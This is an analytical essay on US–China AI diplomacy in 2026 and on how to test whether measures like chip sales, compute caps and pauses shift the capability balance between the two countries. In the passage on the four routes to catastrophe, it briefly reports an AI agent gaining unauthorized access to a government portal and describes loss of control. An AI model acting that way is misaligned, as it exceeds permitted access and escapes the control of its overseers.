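# Sorting international AI measures by their effect on the US–China capability balance

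## The US–China AI talks and the question of relative capability

On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The two countries could keep competing for the lead in AI while promising that neither would start a major military operation without human involvement. The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent supported both steps, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against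 dangerous Chinese models.

The two steps differ in their effect on the capability balance, meaning how the AI strength of the United States compares with China's on a stated metric. The chip rules affect the balance directly, while the military pledge, on Bessent's account, leaves it unchanged. Negotiators could propose many other measures, such as shared safety tests, limits on computing power and pauses in training. Both governments will want to know which way each measure would shift the balance, because that affects whether they will sign. A measure's effect on the balance is a separate question from how much it would improve safety.

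American AI companies have led Chinese ones by some months. The policy analysts Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that US export controls on chips and chip-making equipment had slowed China's efforts to catch up but could only delay its development of very powerful AI. If they are right, the US has to deal with a capable rival whether its lead grows or shrinks.

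### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, under President Joe Biden. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares each side's account of the talks. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and had complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and had objected to US restrictions on their AI sector, so the dispute over chips was part of the safety talks from the start. China's Foreign Ministry sent its department for North America to lead its delegation and seemed to treat AI as one pillar of the wider relationship, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department treated it as a specialized security problem.

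One result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers deals from Boeing aircraft to poultry but does not mention AI. The Chinese foreign minister did not list it among the outcomes in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) either. A ministry spokesman confirmed only on May 19 that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments,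 according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke broadly of developing and governing AI for the common welfare, while Bessent described narrower talks aimed at keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was doubtful, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

Xi's return visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, produced firmer commitments. At consultations between the two countries just before the visit, Bessent pressed for a channel through which each side could alert the other to serious AI incidents. On the eve of the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The two governments nonetheless agreed to set up a regular dialogue and the incident channel. They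 also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' September texts, which are similar but differ in wording. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, though AI researchers usually use the term for systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House reported both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference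 in vocabulary could matter more than it does in a communiqué once the two sides have to decide what counts as an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

On November 10 Bessent set out what he expected from the next meeting. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump then told NBC that the two had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", so the phrase had no agreed meaning. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relays the interview, also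 reports that Trump refused that day to allow strong regulation of AI. Xi called for keeping the technology under human control.

The military pledge is hardly more definite. Reports of it rest on Bessent's interview and cite no text that both governments published. More than a week after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

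It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of November 17, two days before the summit, it was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had promised that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, but AsiaOne's report of his remarks afterward does not mention a separate session of officials. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The same report lists tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce as topics for that meeting, but does not list AI.

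### When a state refuses a deal that benefits both sides

Trump's doubt about guardrails between competitors reflects an old problem in the study of international relations. A state's absolute gain from an agreement is how much better off it is than without one, and its relative gain is how that gain compares with its rival's. A deal can make both states better off and still leave one further behind the other.

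Joseph Grieco made the best-known case that states care about the second quantity in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). No world government protects states from each other, he argued, so each has to worry that a partner who gains more today will use the extra strength against it later. He put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k (always above zero) is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. The state refuses the deal if U is below zero. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula for state A, which is considering a deal with state B.

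| A's gain (V) | B's gain (W) | Worth to A if k = 0.5 | If k = 1 | If k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −3 | −7 |

All three deals make A better off in absolute terms. When B gains more, A accepts only if k is smaller than V/(W − V), which is 1.5 in the second row and 0.25 in the third. In the first row, k has no effect because A and B gain equally. Grieco expected k to be high between rivals and in security matters, and lower between old allies. He also expected states to look for deals that roughly preserve the initial balance of capabilities, and to use side payments to even out any remaining imbalance.

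Duncan Snidal accepted in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains can block cooperation between two states. But the concern weakens quickly as the number of states grows, because a state that turns down a good deal with one rival falls behind the others that keep making deals. Even between two states, Snidal found, the concern matters much less unless their absolute payoffs already form something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

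Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why states refuse uneven deals by the losses they would suffer in a war, rather than by their preferences. In its model, states care only about their own absolute gains over two periods, but a state that comes out of the first period stronger may attack in the second. The weaker state refuses an uneven deal in order to survive if the losses from war are small enough to make such an attack worthwhile, but accepts it, with the same preferences, if they are too large.

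Snidal's exception for many states does little to reduce the concern about relative gains here. Trump described the AI race in May as "mostly the two of us", and relative gains matter most between two states. Snidal's other condition is more useful because it distinguishes between measures. A limit on computing power looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since each side would do best by cheating while the other complied. Avoiding a war over a misread accident looks much less like one. On Powell's account, the main question is whether a lead in AI could ever make an attack worthwhile. If nuclear weapons would make a war ruinous however good one side's AI became, both governments can accept some uneven deals. If a large lead might let one side disable the other's defenses with few losses, even a modest shift in capability is a reason to refuse. Nobody can settle that question from the models of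 1991, and officials who answer it differently will disagree about the same treaty.

The Chinese government officially rejects the zero-sum view. Wang Yi told reporters in May that competition should stay within proper limits. Brundage and Werner take a middle view, in which both countries want humanity to survive and could profit from AI, but have conflicting interests in how the gains and the power are distributed.

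### Balance-neutral and balance-binding measures

A balance-neutral measure leaves the capability balance close to where it would have been without the measure, with existing export controls and domestic rules still in place. The incident channel is an example, since a warning that a system has malfunctioned helps the other side prepare but does little to help it build a stronger model.

A balance-binding measure limits or changes the relative capability of the two countries, by design or in effect. "Binding" here does not refer to legal force, so the term can include a voluntary promise and exclude a treaty. For example, a compute cap limits the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Suppose that without a cap the largest American training run would use 10 units of computing power and the largest Chinese run 4. A cap of 5 units for both countries would halve the American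 run and leave the Chinese one unchanged, reducing the ratio between them from 2.5 to 1.25.

In Grieco's formula, a measure is balance-neutral when the gap in capability gains, W − V, is close to zero. Even a very suspicious government then has no relative-gains reason to refuse it, though it may refuse for other reasons, such as cost, secrecy or a belief that the other side will not keep its word. A government may accept a balance-binding measure if it gets something in return or fears the alternative more.

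Whether a measure slows AI development is separate from whether it changes the capability balance. A halt of equal length in both countries could slow them both and leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. A large sale of American chips to China could shift the balance without slowing either country.

### Four routes to catastrophe

The value of a neutral measure depends on which danger it addresses. Officials and analysts in both countries describe four broad ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

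The risk Bessent named in May was misuse by non-state actors. Brundage and Werner give the example of someone who adapts a language model to biochemistry, uses it to invent a new pathogen and releases the pathogen. Such an attacker could strike either country, or a disease could reach both, so both governments stand to lose. In comments collected in *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also counts the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks.

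Xiao also warns of accidental escalation between states, in which one side's AI system malfunctions and the other side mistakes the result for a deliberate attack and responds. The nuclear understanding of 2024 and the military pledge of 2026 are both relevant to this risk.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Some small incidents already resemble this. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, ChinaTechNews.com reported. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, have warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. A system beyond its developer's control would endanger the developer's own country as well as its rival.

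The remaining route is deliberate use of AI by one state against another, whether through cyberattack, coercion or war. Here the two governments' interests conflict most sharply. Bessent argues for keeping the American lead because of this danger, pointing to Chinese models already used in cyberattacks. Beijing can reason the same way about American models. A shift in the balance that makes one country feel safer can make the other feel less safe. A balance-neutral measure, by definition, barely changes the gap, but it can still restrict what either side does with its AI. Fear of the rival also increases the other dangers. Brundage and Werner warn that a Chinese leadership convinced that American AI threatened its rule might cut corners on safety to catch up, or even go to war.

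## How to test whether a measure shifts the balance

Analysts can test whether a measure shifts the capability balance in five steps:

1. Write down exactly what the measure obliges each side to do.
2. Fix the baseline, meaning the path each country would follow without the measure.
3. Estimate each side's capability on both paths, at the same date.
4. Compare the change in the gap with a tolerance, meaning the largest shift that still counts as neutral.
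5. Repeat the estimate for a later date, and for the case where one side cheats.

Naval negotiators faced similar choices a century ago. At the Washington conference of November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships, the largest warships, and scrap some of their older ones. His speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), took each navy's existing strength, including ships under construction, as the starting point and measured it by capital ship tonnage. The ratio between the navies was harder to settle. Japanese planners demanded at least 70 percent of American strength, while American planners insisted on no more than 60 percent, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

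### The formula and an example

Let A and B be the two countries' capabilities on some metric. A0 and B0 are their capabilities on the baseline path, and A1 and B1 are their capabilities on the path with the measure.

Effect on the gap = (A1 − B1) − (A0 − B0)

Effect on the ratio = (A1 ÷ B1) ÷ (A0 ÷ B0)

A result of 0 in the first formula, or 1 in the second, means no shift. A higher result favors country A and a lower one favors country B.

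Suppose that without an agreement the leader's capability would be 100 and the follower's 40, in invented units. The table shows how three possible cuts would change these numbers.

| Terms | A | B | Gap | Effect on the gap | Ratio | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 40 | 60 | | 2.5 | |
| Both cut 10 percent | 90 | 36 | 54 | −6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both cut 10 units | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
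| Only the leader cuts 10 units | 90 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 2.25 | 0.9 |

With a tolerance of 5 units on the gap and 5 percent on the ratio, the equal percentage cut is neutral only by the ratio, and the equal cut in units is neutral only by the gap. A leader therefore has reason to propose equal cuts in units and a follower equal percentages, and both can truthfully call their offer equal. The two sides have to choose a metric, such as chips, model performance or months of lead, before they can calculate whether a measure is neutral.

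In the last row, the follower breaks its promise to make the cut, and the balance moves toward the follower in both the gap and the ratio. If only the follower kept the promise, the result would be 100 and 30, with the gap growing by 10 and the ratio rising from 2.5 to 3.3.

### Fixing the obligation and the baseline

Nobody can test a promise to allow "some" chip sales until it specifies how many. For AI chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the key question is whether the US sells China a few hundred thousand or several million.

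Estimates of how much a measure allows can vary widely even when it sets a written limit. In January 2026 the US government capped sales of chips like the H200 to China at half of US sales. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips under the rule, more than twice what Chinese factories would probably make that year. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) put the possible total at 2 million. Because the cap depends on US sales, analysts have to forecast those sales to work out how many chips the rule permits.

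The baseline needs the same care, because the world would keep changing without the measure. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2017), defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared two versions of the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis and found that both encourage agencies to forecast changes in markets and regulations, and to consider how well people comply with existing rules.

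The baseline for AI changed on November 19, 2026, when the Commerce Department's new chip rule took effect. Overseas data centers now need a US license to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also extended license requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. An October estimate that assumed Chinese companies could keep renting computing power from overseas data centers now has the wrong baseline.

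Today's export controls are a policy, though people often mistake them for the absence of one. The US bans sales of its most advanced chips to China to keep an edge, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, and senators are seeking tougher laws. A US promise to freeze the rules would therefore look like inaction but could help China, because it would rule out tightening that might otherwise come. The two governments could also agree on every number and still disagree about who gave something up, because they may use different baselines. Beijing may measure from a world without controls, where lifting them only restores what China would have had, while Washington would count the same step as a concession.

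### Estimating the effect and setting a tolerance

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power made in 2026 as China, and that unlimited H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The result depends on how many chips Chinese customers want and how far developers can use a faster number format that only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support.

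The comparison probably overstates the effect of the sales. Its baseline leaves out smuggling, but its scenarios with sales assume that China also smuggles some Blackwells. Part of the fall therefore comes from smuggling and would happen without the sales. A fair test would assume the same amount of smuggling in the baseline and the sales scenarios, unless the sales would change it.

A tolerance can also be written into law, as Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed in a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026). Under the draft, officials would publish metrics for AI hardware, including processing power and memory bandwidth, and estimate each year how much of that hardware China and other adversaries own or rent. They would normally refuse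 any export license that took the adversaries' total above 5 percent of the American total.

AI Frontiers puts the current US-to-China ratio between 9:1 and 12:1. That means China alone has 8 to 11 percent of the American total, so officials would start with a presumption against every sale. AI Frontiers also describes a looser proposal from Moolenaar, which would stop exports whenever the ratio falls below 10:1. Under that rule, sales would stop if the true ratio were 9:1 and continue if it were 12:1, and nobody knows which is closer. Estimates of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei could make in 2025 ranged from 200,000 (the Trump administration) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis).

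This uncertainty matters more when setting a limit on the ratio itself than when estimating how much a measure would change it. Suppose the US has 100 units of computing power, China has between 8.3 and 11.1, and a sale would add 5 to China's total. The ratio of US to Chinese computing power would fall from 12 to 7.5 on the low estimate of China's total, or from 9 to 6.2 on the high one. The fall is between 31 and 38 percent, far outside any reasonable tolerance. A small measure, such as an exchange of testing methods, would be harder to judge.

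The right tolerance depends on what a government wants from its lead. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. That goal allows no narrowing. AI Frontiers favors a fixed ratio of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow a small loss in exchange for sales. In Powell's account of war and relative gains, the tolerance should depend on whether a shift could make an attack worthwhile, but there is no accepted way to translate chip counts into that risk.

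### Later dates and cheating

A measure can favor one country at first and the other later. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own, which weakens American leadership. If that is right, a chip sale to China that narrows the American lead now could preserve some of it later.

The Institute for Progress disagrees, arguing that China cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand, so American chips would add to Chinese supply instead of replacing it. It also expects Beijing to keep buying Chinese chips and subsidizing their makers whatever the US does. This argument is strong for 2026, when factory capacity limited Chinese output, but weaker as an answer to Brookings about the 2030s, because estimates for a single year cannot show how fast an industry would have grown under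 a different policy. Analysts should report the effects in 2026 and the 2030s separately.

The effect of cheating needs a separate estimate because even a deal with balanced terms can give one side more incentive to break it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled an agreement to pause the development of more capable AI. In the illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries honor the pause, the gap stays at six months. If only the leader honors it, the follower overtakes after 12 months. The date matters here too, because computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up in less time.

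An analyst should estimate how far one side's cheating could shift the balance before the other side noticed and responded. If that shift exceeds the tolerance, the measure is neutral only while both sides comply.

### Shifting the balance and slowing the frontier

The formula covers only the balance. The table sorts four measures by their effect on the balance and by whether they slow the frontier, the most advanced AI anyone has built.

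| | Does not slow the frontier | Slows the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not shift the balance** | Pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions | Training pause of equal length in both countries |
| **Shifts the balance** | Large sale of American AI chips to China | Slowdown that applies only to the United States |

To see why the pause and the chip sale are in opposite corners, suppose that without either measure both countries would double their capability in a year, from 100 and 40 to 200 and 80. A one-year pause in both countries would hold them at 100 and 40. The ratio would be 2.5 with or without the pause, but the frontier would be at 100 instead of 200. Suppose instead that there is no pause and the US sells China enough chips to raise its capability to 120 by the end of the year. The frontier still reaches 200, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7.

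The pause is neutral by the ratio but not by the gap, which would be 60 units instead of 120. The ratio stays the same only because the two countries were growing at the same rate. If the follower had been on course for 100 units, the ratio would have fallen to 2 without the pause, so a pause that kept it at 2.5 would favor the leader. Gan describes the gap as fixed because it does not change once the pause begins, but the test here compares it with the gap that would have existed without the pause, which could be larger or smaller.

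The same distinction applies to measures meant to preserve today's balance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines chips with built-in compliance checks, describes caps that would prevent any state from getting too far ahead. The caps could apply to inputs, such as computing power, or to the measured capability of finished systems. Such a cap is balance-binding if one country would otherwise have pulled away, even if the balance looks stable while the cap is in force.

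The chip sale could also slow frontier AI development if chips were scarce. The Institute for Progress notes that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory and factory capacity, so making more H200s for China could leave fewer Blackwells for American developers.

A government might accept a slowdown that applied mostly to its own AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the US has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and has built a system able to do almost all remote work. China threatens war if American development continues, and the two governments agree to let China check that the US is moving slowly. In return, China might get older models or a share of the economic gains. The US accepts a loss of relative capability to avoid a war that could turn nuclear.

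### Intent and perception

A measure's stated purpose is poor evidence of its effect. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of arms control at the end of the Cold War, argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations spoke of "strategic stability" while reshaping the nuclear balance in America's favor. The same caution applies to measures that a government presents as defensive. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November chip rule, described the rule's aim as stopping customers from getting around existing restrictions. The rule's effect on the balance depends on how much computing power Chinese developers were renting abroad and how much of it they can replace.

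A government decides whether to sign based on the perceived effect, its own estimate of how the measure would shift the balance, which may differ from the actual effect. Analysts should therefore also run the formula with the numbers the rival is likely to believe. The equal 10 percent cut, for example, leaves the United States at 90 and China at 36. If Chinese officials suspected that American companies would keep training in secret, they would expect 100 and 36 instead, which would raise the ratio from 2.5 to 2.8 under an agreement that American officials considered neutral.

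China may also count capabilities that the United States leaves out. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Analysts who hold that view would see little restraint in a pledge that covered only government systems.

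Who proposes a measure can affect how each side judges it. In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues found experimentally that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favorably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. Chinese officials might likewise think an American proposal favors the United States, even if they would have accepted the same terms from their own side.

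## Choosing which balance to measure

A measure's effect on the US–China balance can depend on the metric. Suppose American companies own 100 units of AI computing power and Chinese companies own 10, but the Chinese companies also rent 5 of the American units through data centers abroad. The US-to-China ratio is 10 by ownership and 6.3 by use (95 units to 15). Banning the rentals would leave the ownership ratio unchanged and raise the use ratio to 10. The US chip rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals. Beijing could truthfully complain that its companies lost computing power, even as Washington truthfully replied that the rule took no chips from anyone.

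Negotiators therefore have to name the balance they want to protect. The main options are to compare the two countries by the capability of their best models, their computing power, their capacity to run AI agents, the adoption of AI across their economies, their military use of AI, or the worldwide use of their open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

### Best-model capability

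The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. At the end of 2025, the top American score was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the top Chinese score was 145, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the gap of nearly 9 points equaled 7 or 8 months of progress.

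In a newer comparison by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months in the first months of 2026. If scores rose by 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to close. Progress may have sped up, but part of the mismatch could arise because scores jump when companies release new models.

The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that those jumps make any lag in months depend on how it is defined. Suppose a Chinese model scores 145 in December, and the leading American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July. The lag is 11 months if an analyst matches the Chinese model to the American model that scored just below it, 5 months if they match it to the one just above, and 8 months if they draw a straight line between the two American scores.

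The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind the frontier. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cyberattack skill to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, as these CAISI scores (in percent) show.

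| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fix faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Build attacks on browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

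The science test hardly separates the models because all of them answer nearly everything correctly. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, which may explain some of the difference. The two tests also involve different tasks, fixing faults and rewriting whole programs. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on its private test CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6.

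Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March, according to Caixin Global (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record, evidently using a different series. Stanford took its figure from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. These ratings have no natural zero. If two models are rated 1,500 and 1,460, the leader is 2.7 percent ahead. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would cut the lead to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. The Epoch index has no natural zero either, so analysts who use these scores should calculate a measure's effect on the difference between them, not on their ratio.

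Comparing only the best model from each country also leaves out all the others. Stanford counted 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. A measure that held back one laboratory might therefore set the United States back more than China.

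The gap has kept changing since CAISI tested GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced its successor, GLM-5.3, in August, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* placed the new model roughly at the frontier on tests of coding agents. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Four to nine months is a reasonable range for the gap in late 2026, and the lower figures come mostly from coding and cyber tests.

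### Models that laboratories have not released

Most of these comparisons cover only released models, but a laboratory can finish a model months before releasing it, or offer it to only a few customers. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model.

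CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview. Without that model, the best American score on ExploitBench in the table would be 40.7 instead of 57.2, and the lead over GLM-5.2 would shrink from 36 points to 19. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its scores better reflect what the companies have than what an ordinary customer can use.

Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while a Chinese laboratory finishes an equal one in August and releases it immediately. The Chinese laboratory is two months behind measured by release and seven months behind measured by possession. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too, but probably for less time. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). One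 delay is weak evidence, and foreign testers cannot examine a model that a laboratory keeps private.

### Why a lag in months can hide a growing gap

A seven-month lag is a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. Seven months of progress is 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

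AI that helps with AI research could raise the rate of progress much further. Suppose the leader's capability, measured in useful work, doubles every 12 months, and the follower is seven months behind on the same path. The leader is then 1.5 times as strong. If AI systems doing research cut the doubling time to four months, the same seven-month lag would make the leader 3.4 times as strong. Even if the follower had narrowed the lag to five months, the leader would be 2.4 times as strong, so its advantage in capability would have grown even though the lag had shrunk.

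It is unclear how much AI will speed up its own development. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) discussed this with Jean-Stanislas Denain, head of Epoch AI's Insights Team, and reported that both were very uncertain about where the field was heading.

The lag also does not show how much a follower depends on the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capability, which comes from its own chips, talent and data, from capability it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If the leader slowed down, a follower that relies on distillation would have less new material to copy, so it would take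 longer to overtake the leader.

Observers disagree about how much of China's AI capability is derived from American models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. If the committee is right, the same seven-month lag would give the United States more room to slow down than it would if Interconnects is right.

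### Computing power and the capacity to run agents

Chips are physical objects, so in principle inspectors can count them. AI Frontiers' estimate of the current ratio, between 9:1 and 12:1 in America's favor, is the most useful single figure, but any such figure depends on three different counts: the chips a country's companies own, the chips they rent abroad, and the chips their factories make. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that by May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or 750,000 in all, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any. It also reports that Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments within China in 2025. If those chips are weaker than American ones, their share of the computing power is smaller.

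Even a perfect count would measure only an input. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 came out about two months earlier and scored only 2 points higher. A cap on training compute could therefore greatly change the ratio of inputs without much effect on the gap between models.

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and a country's capacity to run them depends on how many chips it has and how much computing each task takes. If both countries used equally efficient models and devoted the same share of their chips to agents, the United States could run 9 to 12 times as many as China, based on AI Frontiers' ratio. If Chinese models needed half as much computing per task as American ones, the advantage would fall to between 4.5 and 6 times. Model size affects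 efficiency. GLM-5.3 has about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3, a rival model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it needs much less memory to run.

Counting agents also leaves out how often they succeed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models in six and seven. At these rates, the closed models would complete six or seven times as many attacks as Kimi K3 with the same number of agents.

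### Adoption across the economy

A country can lead in inventing a technology and gain less from it than a rival that uses it more widely, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, raise a country's power mainly by raising productivity across many industries, which takes decades. In the late 19th century Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering through more of its economy and grew stronger as a result. Ding calls this process diffusion, which here means adoption at home, not the passage of a leader's discoveries to its rival. He attributes differences in diffusion largely to the number of ordinary engineers a country trains.

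Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so an assessment based on its best models would overstate its power. Fudan University describes the opposite worry in Washington, that China could be the first to deploy AI on a large scale even if American companies build the strongest models. Ding's cases unfolded over decades, which may make them a poor guide to AI. If a lead in AI research gave one country a decisive advantage within a few years, adoption elsewhere in the economy would matter less.

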